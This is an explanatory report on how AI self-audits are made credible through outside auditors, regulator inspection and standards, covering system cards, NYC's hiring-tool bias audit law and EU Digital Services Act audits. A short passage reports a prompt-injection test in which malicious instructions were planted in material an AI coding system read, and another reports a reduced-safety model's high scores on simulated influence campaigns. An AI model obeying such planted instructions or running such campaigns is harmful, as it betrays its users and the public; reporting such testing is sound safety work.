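# Making Company Self-Audits of AI Systems Credible: Outside Auditors, Regulator Inspection and Published Standards

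## What a company self-audit is and why outsiders doubt it

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system, or of the company responsible for it, against written requirements. Companies that build or use AI do most of this checking themselves and report their own results, if at all. Customers, investors, regulators and people affected by the systems then have to decide how much to believe. To help them, a company can hire an outside auditor, a regulator can send inspectors, a standards body can publish rules for the work, and an authority can oversee the auditors. Accountants and medical device makers have worked under such arrangements for decades, but lawmakers have only recently begun to apply them to AI.

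### The basic terms

A self-audit, also called a first-party or internal audit, is a structured check of an AI system, or of safety practices, by the company responsible for them. A third-party audit is a check by an organisation outside the company, whoever hires it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) uses "third-party" more narrowly, for auditors the company did not hire, such as regulators and journalists, and calls outsiders the company does hire "external" auditors.

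An attestation combines the two kinds of work. The company prepares a statement or assessment, and an outside auditor signs an opinion on it. Company accounts are a familiar example: management prepares them, and an accounting firm signs the opinion.

Assurance is the degree of confidence that an audit's conclusion justifies. An auditor who reruns a company's tests provides more assurance than one who reads the test report and finds it consistent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels. At the highest level, the auditor can rule out serious deception by the company. The paper also distinguishes verification, which confirms a specific claim, such as how much computing power went into training, from evaluation, which measures what a system or an organisation is like. An audit can involve both.

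An audit's results can also depend on whether the auditor examines the model, which is the trained system itself, or the product, which is the model together with the filters, instructions and software around it. The difference can be large, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows. (A system card is the report on testing that a developer publishes alongside a new model.) When a cybersecurity filter flags a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In one test, an automated attacker planted malicious instructions in material that the system had to read during coding tasks, and 9.26% of the attacks succeeded. But Opus 4.8 had answered 95% of the requests, and no attack succeeded among the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. With a further filter switched on, the overall attack success rate fell to 2.05%.

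A reader couldn't learn from those figures whether the company protects its models from theft, or what happens when its safety staff object to a launch. The auditor has to examine the whole organisation to find out. Brundage and colleagues argue for this wider view because a company can cause harm with a model it uses only internally.

### One internal audit, step by step

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) gives the best-known description of a self-audit. Eight of its nine authors worked at Google. The paper sets out five stages (scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection) and illustrates them with an invented consultancy, Company X. One client wants a smile detector to trigger the cameras in its photo booths, and another wants a tool to screen for child abuse. Company X judges both projects against its own five principles, including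 safety, privacy and non-discrimination.

In the scoping stage, the auditors work out what the product is for and whom it could hurt. The product team provides its requirements document and confirms which principles apply. The auditors write an ethical review of the intended use and an assessment of its social impact, but do little work with the system itself. The worst outcome they foresee is an annoyed or excluded customer for the photo booth, and a child's death or the separation of a family for the screening tool.

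They then map which teams built which parts of the system, which models feed into the product, and who can answer questions. They interview engineers because choices that look sensible individually can combine badly. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering technique in which the team lists the ways a design could fail and ranks them for testing. At this stage the smile detector looks less harmless, because its failures fall hardest on people with autism and people whose culture has different norms about smiling.

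In the third stage, the auditors work through a checklist of documents. The most important are the model card, which summarizes a model's intended use and its performance for different groups of people, and the datasheet, which summarizes where the training data came from and whom it covers. The datasheet for the smile detector shows that 77.8% of the people in the photographs are 45 or younger. If a document is missing, the auditors can require the product team to write it late, or can write it themselves. The second option is a weakness in the design, because the auditors then judge evidence they produced.

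Testing follows the earlier ranking of failures. The auditors feed the smile detector inputs chosen to make it fail, and run the screening tool on varied profiles to see whether it has picked up associations with race or income. They find that the smile detector works worse for some under-represented groups. They rate each risk high, middle or low according to its likelihood and severity.

In the reflection stage, the auditors compare the results with the principles, agree a repair plan with the engineers and write a summary report. They also keep every document from the process on file so that someone else could later reconstruct the decisions. The company then decides whether to release the system. Company X can release the smile detector once it has retrained the model on more varied photographs and made the smile trigger opt-in. It may delay or cancel the screening tool. Raji and colleagues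 leave open how much worse a system may perform for one group before it fails the audit. They note that safety engineers usually set such a threshold and that something similar could be worked out for ethics.

Developers of the most capable models now run a much larger version of this exercise before a release. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has chapters on biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, the model's ability to improve AI, and safeguards. Anthropic's card of September 2026 runs to more than 200 pages. The company has since upgraded the models that card covers (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

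Anthropic set much of that card's scope in advance in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which names the catastrophic risks the company tests for and defines capability thresholds. A model reaches the "CB-1" threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training produce chemical or biological weapons. It reaches "CB-2" if it could replace the scarce experts a team would need to develop new weapons of these kinds. Staff and outside specialists then tested several snapshots of the model, including one without its safeguards. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two automated virology tasks, and the company treats any score above 0.80 as notable. Biology experts who worked with it gave it a median rating of 2 out of 4 for helpfulness. Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0.

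Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1 and applied the matching protections. It judged that the model fell short of CB-2, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that take expertise to catch. No single score settles these judgements. Outside testers contributed evidence, but Anthropic wrote the criteria, ran most of the evaluations, interpreted the results and decided to release the model.

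### Why companies audit themselves

Companies have good reasons to audit their own systems. The people who built a system know it better than anyone outside the company, and few outsiders can see as much of it. When Raji and colleagues wrote, an outside auditor could typically only send queries to a finished system and read the answers, because companies guarded their training data and intermediate models as trade secrets. In-house auditors can inspect the data, question the engineers and trace a bad result back to the decision behind it. They can also send a design back or argue for dropping it before release, whereas outside audits tended to come after a system had already affected people.

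Some outside testers now get access to models before release, but they have little time. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity organisation received access to OpenAI's model on 26 October 2026, and OpenAI released it on 17 November. A first round of tests, work on a revised version of the model and a final report all had to fit into about three weeks. Anthropic's staff, by comparison, can test snapshots of a model throughout training.

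Self-audits also help third-party auditors who come later, because the records from a careful internal audit may be the best evidence available to them.

### Two reasons for doubt

The obvious reason to doubt a self-audit is that the company wants its product to pass. Raji and colleagues conceded that in-house auditors necessarily share an interest with the organisation they audit, and warned of audits that become "simply acts of reputation management". The pressure to pass is stronger at companies racing each other to release. Brundage and colleagues describe developers who compete on capability and speed while also deciding whether their own systems are too risky to release. They also describe safety teams under pressure to narrow their scope or sign off early.

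Outsiders can have reason to doubt a self-audit even when the company is honest. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1, in a variant with reduced safety training, could run online influence campaigns, one to suppress votes and one to deepen domestic polarisation. The model scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, within the range the company associates with "Tier 2", one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because scores so close to the ceiling no longer separate levels of ability, and because the campaigns' targets were simulated, whereas the Tier 2 definition depends partly on how real people respond. Both criticisms of the test are fair, but an outsider cannot tell whether the company would have pressed them as hard after a comfortably low score. Anthropic did publish the scores, which allows others to dispute its interpretation, and the fully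 trained model refused the tasks.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, made a related complaint about the successor model. He wrote that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides whether the model has crossed a line, without making clear what higher number would have crossed it. He thinks most of the resulting decisions are good and agreed with the one on biology, but he rejected the finding on automated research. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had based that finding partly on seeing no sustained doubling in its pace of AI progress that it could attribute to AI. Mowshowitz notes that days before his review, the independent evaluator METR put the speed-up inside the company at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. Because that estimate is so close to a doubling, it matters a good deal who decides whether the model has crossed the line.

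Outsiders would have another reason for doubt even if no company had a stake in the outcome of its own audit. Developers do not fully understand what they build, and close-knit teams can talk themselves out of their worries. SecureBio tested an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, with the outer filters off, on a benchmark of requests for help in evading biological screening. The model rarely refused, unlike earlier OpenAI models at the same stage. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The test showed that one of two layers of defence had weakened. It is not evidence that the public was ever exposed, because versions with full production safeguards had refused all along.

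Outsiders make mistakes too. Gray Swan, the firm behind the attack tests on Fable 5.1, discovered that it had mislabelled runs in earlier system cards, listing some Claude models as working without extended reasoning when they had used it. An outside check is useful mainly because outsiders are unlikely to make the same mistakes as the company.

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) gives more mundane reasons for distrust. Organisations carry out internal audits in different ways and seldom show outsiders the results. Long public system cards partly address the lack of disclosure, but they do less to make audits consistent as long as developers choose their own tests and thresholds.

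Hiring an outside auditor therefore solves only part of the problem. An outsider can notice things the company's own staff miss, even when the company pays for the audit, but an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year also has an interest in the company passing. A journalist doesn't depend on the company for work, but usually sees only what any user sees.

### Five questions about any audit

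Arrangements for checking a company differ in many details, but five questions bring most of the important ones into view.

1. Who picks and pays the checker? Under the auditee-pays model the audited company does both, and can go elsewhere after an unwelcome report.
2. What may the checker see?
3. Against which criteria does the checker judge? Audit criteria are the written requirements that the company has to meet. They can come from a law, a standards body or the company's own policy. An auditing standard is something else, namely published rules on how to do the audit: what evidence to gather, how to stay independent, what to document and report.
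4. Who checks the checker? Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation, the formal recognition that an auditor is competent and independent.
5. What follows a bad finding? It might be a repair, a delay, a fine or public embarrassment. It might also be nothing.

Auditors can have several kinds of access to an AI system. With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs to the system and sees only the outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the system's workings, such as the probabilities that a language model assigns to possible next words. White-box access lets the auditor examine the model itself, including its weights, the numbers that training produces. Documentary access covers the records around the model, such as training logs, test results, design files and meeting minutes.

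Researchers disagree about how much of this an auditor needs. Cen and Alur treat black-box access as the minimum. It yields evidence that is clearly about the system itself, and the auditor can repeat the same test after the developer changes the system's internals. They accept that it cannot reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and that auditors will often need more, but they think access to the entire training process is often unnecessary. Brundage and colleagues ask for much more, including model internals, governance records and interviews with staff, in proportion to the confidence the audit is meant to give. Part of the disagreement comes from what is being audited, since queries can test a model or a product but not a company's decision-making.

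### What a pass is worth

All five answers bear on how often an auditor passes a company that does not comply, an error called a false pass. A short calculation with invented figures shows why this error matters so much.

Suppose that 70 of 100 companies comply with some requirement, and that any auditor passes 95% of those. A strict auditor also passes 20% of the companies that do not comply. A lenient one passes 80% of them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that a company complies once it has passed:

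P(complies, given a pass) = P(pass, given that it complies) × P(complies) ÷ P(pass)

In terms of the 100 companies, that means dividing the compliant passes by all the passes.

| Invented figures, per 100 companies | Strict auditor | Lenient auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Passes among the 70 that comply | 66.5 | 66.5 |
| Passes among the 30 that do not | 6 | 24 |
| All passes | 72.5 | 90.5 |
| Share of passes that are deserved | about 92% | about 73% |

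Before any audit, an outsider should be 70% confident that a randomly chosen company is compliant. A pass from the strict auditor raises that to about 92%, but a pass from the lenient one raises it only to about 73%, which hardly justifies the fee. If an auditor passed non-compliant companies at the same 95% rate as compliant ones, a pass, however long the report, would leave the outsider's confidence at 70%.

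An outsider who cannot tell the two auditors apart, and thinks each is equally likely to have done the audit, should be about 82% confident after a pass. The strict auditor's clients then get less credit than they deserve and the lenient auditor's clients get more, so a company has little reason to choose the strict one. This weak incentive is much of the argument for having someone oversee the auditors.

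Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor starts from a presumption and asks whether the evidence is strong enough to overturn it. If the auditor presumes compliance, a company can pass because the evidence is thin, so it gains by disclosing little. Presuming noncompliance puts the burden of proof on the company, which must then produce enough evidence to pass.

Outsiders rarely know an auditor's rate of false passes. They cannot work it out from the number of passes, because they do not know how many companies comply. To find it, someone has to repeat the measurements, as researchers did with the pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

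## New York City's hiring law: compulsory bias audits by outside auditors

Some makers of hiring software paid outsiders to audit their products before any law required it. Pymetrics, which scored job applicants on short computer games, paid computer scientists at Northeastern University to test whether its software met a US rule of thumb on discrimination. The company and the researchers agreed the questions in advance, and the researchers could read the source code. Their 2021 paper, co-written with pymetrics staff, was broadly favourable, but they did not examine whether the games predicted job performance. HireVue, which sells video interviews and other assessments, hired the consultancy O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing. That audit covered only ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. HireVue announced a favourable result in January 2021 but required people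 to accept its conditions before reading the report.

Both companies picked the auditor, paid for the work and helped set its scope. A company that expected a bad result could have skipped the audit. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini surveyed the field for *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022) and recommended compulsory independent audits against clear standards. They also wanted companies to disclose the main findings and tell people when an algorithm was used to judge them, and they wanted some formal evaluation of the auditors. By then New York City had passed a law that required an outside audit, a published summary and a notice to applicants, but it did not provide for oversight of the auditors.

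### What the law requires

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for hiring or promotion in the city unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. Enforcement began in July 2023, after the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection revised its draft rules twice.

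The law covers a tool if it produces a score, ranking, classification or recommendation that will "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines that phrase narrowly, to include only cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached some other way. The Department's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023) gives an example of the last case, in which an employer's staff choose ten applicants to interview and its software then removes those who are not a "good fit".

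The law doesn't cover an employer that gives the software's score the same weight as a manager's opinion. Two employers can therefore use the same product on similar applicants, and only one of them will need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and a job seeker has no formal way to challenge that decision. For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 auditors and other practitioners in the second half of 2023 and read the public comments on the draft rules. Civil society groups had asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" test because employers would use it to declare themselves exempt. The city kept the test, as software vendors and other companies wanted.

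The rules disqualify an auditor who has helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, who has an employment relationship with the employer or the vendor during the audit, or who has a financial interest in either. An audit fee evidently does not count as a financial interest, because employers and vendors commission and pay for these audits. This is the auditee-pays model, with few of the restraints other industries put on it. The rules do not limit how long an auditor may serve a client or what else it may sell them. According to the Department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions, auditors do not need the city's approval and the city has no list of approved auditors.

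Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on the employment section of its website. The summary must include the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the results for each group, and the number of people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. The employer must also give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice, with instructions for requesting an alternative, though the rules do not require the employer to offer one. Employers do not have to send the audit to the city.

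A first violation can cost up to $500, and each later one costs $500 to $1,500. Each day an employer uses an unaudited tool counts as a separate violation, as does each failure to give notice.

### The impact ratio

The central figure in every audit is the impact ratio. The auditor works out the share of each group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the group with the highest rate:

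impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 40% of the men who apply and 30% of the women, the ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40, or 0.75. The ratio for men is 1, as it always is for the group with the highest selection rate. Auditors repeat the calculation for each racial and ethnic group and for combinations such as Asian women. They may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The law does not require them to check for bias by age or disability.

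US regulators have long used a "four-fifths rule" to interpret such figures. They generally treat a ratio below 0.8, such as 0.75, as evidence that a selection method works against a group and deserves a closer look, although it does not settle whether the employer broke the law. Local Law 144 has no pass mark. The Department confirms in its published answers that the law requires no specific action after a bad result, and reminds employers that separate laws against discrimination still apply. In one worked example in the city's rules, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit" and Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. Local Law 144 would allow an employer to post that figure and keep using the tool.

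The "culture fit" example uses a second version of the ratio, for tools that score people without selecting them. The auditor finds the median score of the whole sample, then compares the share of each group that scored above it. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argued that this measure cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores how scores are distributed on either side of the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The ratio is a perfect 1.0, but if the 20 highest scorers are all men, an employer that interviews only the top 20 will see no women. Filippi and colleagues worked for Holistic AI, which later became one of the busiest auditors under the law, so they were criticising a measure that their own firm would have to use.

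Cen and Alur point out that the rules also do not specify whether the auditor should test the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. A tool could select men and women at similar rates even though the interviews that follow disadvantage women, or it could select women at a lower rate and later steps could make up the difference.

### How pooled data can hide a problem

Most employers rent their hiring software from a vendor, which may arrange one audit using data from many clients. An example with two hypothetical employers shows what can go wrong.

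| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Employer B | 360 of 900 | 360 of 900 | 1.00 |
| Both together | 400 of 1,000 | 380 of 1,000 | 0.95 |

If women who apply to employer A are half as likely as men to pass the screening, but employer B has nine times as many applicants and passes men and women at the same rate, the pooled figure can show little disparity.

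The city's rules allow employer A to rely on that figure and post 0.95, but it must explain where the data came from. An audit must normally use records of the tool's real use, but these may come from several employers, which need not have been hiring for the same kind of job. An employer can rely on the pooled result if it gave its own records to the auditor, or if it has never used the tool before. The rules don't set a minimum share for an employer's own data or require the auditor to report each employer's figures separately.

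There is a reasonable case for pooling data when a firm is small or has used a tool for only a few months, because it may have too few applicants for its own ratio to mean much. But the rules also allow pooling by employers with enough data for a sound audit of their own. In one example, an employer with three years of records may rely on pooled data as long as it contributes those records.

Published audits rarely include enough detail about their data to show how often pooling hides a bad result. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, but often could not tell how much of an employer's own data had gone into the audit on its website. DCI Consulting Group carried out the audits posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington. These reports seemed to contain results from the same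 underlying analyses of HireVue tools but did not disclose this. Pooling is one plausible explanation, although the researchers could not confirm it.

### Looking for the reports

To see what a job seeker would find, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, recruited and trained 155 students from a large Cornell University lecture course to search for audit reports and notices. The researchers drew 391 employers at random from a list made up mainly of leading internship providers and companies that had hired Cornell graduates. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes searching each employer's website and its profiles on two job sites. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

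Researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had posted both. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York City at the time, 14 (5%) had posted a report. The sample leans towards professional jobs. It also included employers that a pilot search had already shown to have posted reports, so the 5% rate may be higher than in a fresh sample of similar companies.

The students found no audit report for 95% of these employers, but the study cannot show how many of them were breaking the law. An employer may not use such a tool, may not give it enough weight to bring it under the law, or may have put the report somewhere the students did not look. Or it may be breaking the law, either because it has never heard of it or because it paid for an audit and kept the result to itself. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, so they can count the employers that comply but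 not those that don't. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them, which nobody outside those companies could check.

An employer with a bad result also has a reason not to publish it. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for a year of non-compliance at $547,500, or $1,500 a day, and a discrimination case can cost far more. A published ratio below 0.8 could help the plaintiff in such a case. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports the Cornell team collected were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for the companion study said many tools on the market, perhaps most, would score below 0.8, and several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The team could not establish why, and the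 employer may have stopped using the tool in New York.

### Inside the published audits

Some employers do publish unflattering numbers. In the larger collection assembled by Gerchick and colleagues, 53% of the 116 audits, which come from 44 reports by 11 auditors, include at least one ratio below 0.8. This is weaker evidence than it seems against the suspicion that only good results get published, because a single audit contains many ratios and only one has to be low. The law sets no pass mark, so auditors also have less reason to make a figure look better than they would if their clients needed to pass. A client can protect itself more easily by declaring the tool exempt or keeping the report private.

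In 83% of the audits, the auditor lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and in several, applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. These gaps can change the ratios substantially. Suppose a tool selects 40% of men and 36 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, and has also assessed 50 people whose sex nobody recorded. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected every one, the true rate for women would be 36 of 150, or 24%, and the ratio would be 0.6. If it selected all 50, the ratio would be about 1.43.

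Gerchick and colleagues applied this kind of extreme assumption to the published figures and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They accept that the missing applicants probably don't all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as everyone else, the share fell to 28%. Both figures suggest that a reported ratio of 0.9 can be much less reliable than it looks, though I would not read either as an estimate of how many tools are biased.

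When an employer has too few records, the auditor may use "test data" instead, and the city has set no requirements for producing it. About 16% of the reports relied on test data. In some, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, and in another, every group had exactly the same selection rate. Such figures may be no evidence of how a tool treats real people.

Some auditors nevertheless drew confident conclusions. One firm said whether tools had "passed" its own standards, even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool. It may be that none of its clients' tools deserved to fail, or that clients whose tools failed never posted the reports.

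Groves and colleagues interviewed auditors who described some of these problems. The law puts its duties on employers, but vendors often hold the data, and several auditors had trouble getting it from them. One called the vendor "our only adversarial or third party". Non-disclosure agreements between vendors and employers were another obstacle. One auditor said the guidance on choosing data was so loose that a firm acting in bad faith could pick rows that would produce "stellar results". Some auditors guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, although the city forbids this. One client had no data on sex and assumed an even split because the national population is about half female.

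The interviewees also disagreed about what an independent auditor may do. Some saw no conflict in advising a client on how to reduce bias and then auditing the result, and one said working closely with clients had improved their data enough to allow a better audit. Others thought an auditor should give a verdict and no advice, and a few avoided calling themselves auditors for that reason. Two pointed out that US law bars the auditors of public companies from selling certain other services to the same clients. Some early audits came from another department of the employer's own company, although the rules exclude anyone who works for the employer.

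None of these studies recalculated the ratios from applicant records, the way researchers in Gujarat took fresh pollution readings at factories. The studies can therefore show that many reports are incomplete or badly made, but not how many are false.

### The state audits the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. It called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary. The Department had examined the posted audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential cases.

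The 17 are possible violations that nobody has fully investigated, so the two counts do not measure quite the same thing. Even if only half are confirmed, the Department missed most of the violations. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the problems concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. The 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits, compiled at Cornell and by the American Civil Liberties Union. The comparison therefore covers only companies that had made some effort to comply, and does not show how many others should have posted an audit but did not.

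The Department relied mainly on complaints, and few arrived. The Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 helpline by calling about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the Department. In one case the helpline told the caller to take the complaint to the employer. Even a working helpline might not have brought in many cases, because applicants rarely know what software an employer uses or how much the employer relies on it. Wright and colleagues had understood the law to give the Department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller disagreed, saying the Department could look for violations without a complaint but rarely did. The Department had also seldom asked the city's technology office for help, despite its own limited expertise. The UK's data protection regulator, by contrast, has itself inspected makers of recruitment software.

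### The city's reply and the case for the law

The Department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that limited resources had led it to concentrate on complaints. The first point is weak because the Department had done little checking. It agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, better tracking of complaints, staff training and closer reviews of posted audits, with technical help from the city's technology office. It also said it would use interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate, which would bring it closer to inspecting the software as well as the paperwork.

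However, the Department declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations that no one had complained about, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Those refusals matter more than the promises, because an employer that posts nothing is the least likely to attract a complaint. Timko and Schmidt nevertheless expect more structured enforcement, but they work for DCI, which sells these audits and stands to gain if employers expect the same.

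Defenders of the law have better arguments than the Department's. One auditor described it as a flawed but necessary first attempt. Several said it had given clients a reason to document their systems and discuss bias, sometimes for the first time. One employer told the Cornell researchers that it had stopped using automated hiring tools for jobs in New York, although that does not establish whether its human recruiters are any fairer. Publication has also made outside criticism possible. Researchers could find random test data and duplicated results only because employers had to post their audits, whereas companies can keep voluntary audits private. None of these gains shows that the law has reduced discrimination, and Wright and colleagues argue that its design prevents researchers from finding out.

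The written law had changed little by August 2026, when Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, advised employers not to assume that quiet enforcement means low risk. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* requires a study of how such tools affect the city government's own employees but does not amend the audit requirement.

Illinois and Connecticut regulate AI in employment decisions without requiring bias audits. Since January 2026, Illinois has made it a civil rights violation for an employer to use AI that has a discriminatory effect in covered employment decisions, or to fail to give notice that it is using AI. Connecticut's lawmakers borrowed from New York's framework for a law that takes effect in October 2027, but they concentrated on notices to applicants and employees. Courts there may consider evidence that an employer tested its tools for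 bias when they decide a discrimination claim. That gives employers a reason to audit themselves and leaves the courts to judge how far to trust the results.

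## The EU's Digital Services Act: yearly audits of large platforms' own risk assessments

The European Union's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, requires an auditor to decide whether a platform complied with each of several dozen legal duties, including a duty to assess what harm its own algorithms might do. That is far more than New York City's hiring law requires of an auditor, who calculates a set of ratios and never has to say whether they are good enough. Platforms still choose and pay their auditors under the EU law.

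The audits cover only services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission, the EU's executive, designates these services and enforces the Act against them (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The list includes social networks, online shops and pornography sites. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT, which it classes as a search engine.

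### From self-assessment to published audit

The process starts with a self-audit. Article 34 of the Act requires the company to assess, at least once a year, the "systemic risks" of its service, such as the spread of illegal content and damage to elections, public health, children or fundamental rights. The company must examine how its recommender systems (the algorithms that choose what each user sees), moderation, advertising and use of data affect those risks. It must also assess the risks before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. Article 35 then requires it to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks.

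Under Article 37, the company must hire an outside auditor at least once a year. The auditor judges whether the company met these two duties and many others, such as handling complaints and giving researchers access to data. The auditor also checks whether the company kept to any voluntary codes it signed. If the opinion is not fully positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures. The company replies in an "audit implementation report" and can refuse a recommendation if it gives reasons there.

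The company sends the audit report to the Commission and a national regulator, and publishes it along with its risk assessment and its reply to the audit. The Commission can use an audit when it investigates a company, but it must make its own legal findings before imposing a fine.

### The rules for auditors

Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, sets out the Act's main conditions on independence. An auditor must not have sold the platform non-audit services in the previous 12 months, its fee must not depend on the result, and it may not serve the same platform for more than ten years in a row. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), advising on internal controls or moderating content for the platform counts as a non-audit service, but auditing its accounts does not, so one firm may do both audits. The platform itself must check that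 a firm meets the conditions before hiring it. The think tank interface complained in its *Position Statement* that the draft left unclear how platforms were supposed to judge an auditor's independence.

The auditor gets far more access than auditors of hiring tools do. The platform must let the auditor examine its data, documents, computer systems and test environments, question its staff and enter its premises, and must help the auditor get information from contractors. The platform may not influence the auditor's choice of methods or samples.

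The regulation also requires auditors to begin by estimating the risk that they will reach a wrong conclusion about each duty. They then test the platform's internal controls, meaning the procedures it uses to keep itself compliant, and analyse whether it met the duty. Their evidence must be relevant, sufficient and reliable, and they must justify the size of any sample. They must judge whether the platform identified its risks diligently and whether its mitigation measures work, partly by comparing the risks before and after the measures. The recitals, which explain the binding rules, suggest simulated environments, automated data collection and deliberate attempts to make a system fail, but auditors have to test an algorithm directly only if they have "reasonable doubts" or decide that a test is necessary.

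The auditor gives each duty a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and must reach it with a "high but not absolute" level of assurance. If the auditor cannot, the report must explain why. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

### What the published audits contain

Nineteen services published audits in late 2024, and three large accounting firms carried out 17 of them. EY audited ten services, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, while Deloitte audited four and KPMG three. X hired FTI Consulting, and Wikipedia hired Holistic AI, which also audits hiring tools in New York. Zornetta's review tallies the conclusions in all 19 reports. The table shows seven of the services and the total.

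| Service (auditor), 2024 | Compliant | Partly compliant | Not compliant | No conclusion: open investigation | No conclusion: other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook (EY) | 47 | 5 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Instagram (EY) | 50 | 4 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| TikTok (KPMG) | 53 | 11 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| AliExpress (KPMG) | 40 | 19 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| Booking.com (Deloitte) | 33 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 30 |
| X (FTI) | 72 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
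| Wikipedia (Holistic AI) | 77 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All 19 services | 1,063 | 93 | 39 | 53 | 57 |

On these figures, 3% of conclusions were "not compliant". KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) puts the share of negative conclusions in the same round at 11%. The two counts agree if "partly compliant" is counted as negative and the 110 duties on which auditors reached no conclusion are excluded. KPMG sells these audits, so it has an interest in the system appearing to work well, but no other count covers both of the first two rounds.

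KPMG reported that negative conclusions on individual duties fell to 6% in late 2025, when 23 services published audits, and that clean passes rose from 72% to 79%. Yet 19 of the 23 overall opinions were negative, because a single failure makes the overall opinion negative. If a platform had 65 duties and a 6% chance of failing each, independently of the others, it would have only about a 2% chance of avoiding a negative opinion. The conclusions on individual duties are therefore much more informative than the overall opinion.

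Some of the failures were substantial. Zornetta found that in the first round, auditors identified material errors in nearly every platform's published transparency reports. Platforms must also tell people who report illegal content what they decided and how to challenge the decision. In the second round, 43% of conclusions on this duty were negative, up from 15% in the first. One auditor failed a platform for manipulative design, citing its endless scrolling and time-limited offers.

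Auditors had more trouble with the risk assessments. On the core duty in Article 34 to identify and assess risks, 32% of the 2025 conclusions were clean passes, 45% were passes with comments and 5% were negative. In the other 18% of cases, the auditor reached no conclusion. KPMG thinks the platforms' risk procedures have matured, though it wants better documentation. *The Digital Services Act*, a civil society review by EPD and the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, is less favourable about the assessments themselves. It compares the first two sets and finds no meaningful progress in how platforms described and addressed threats to elections and public debate. Both views can be right, because a company can document its procedure better without learning much more about the risk.

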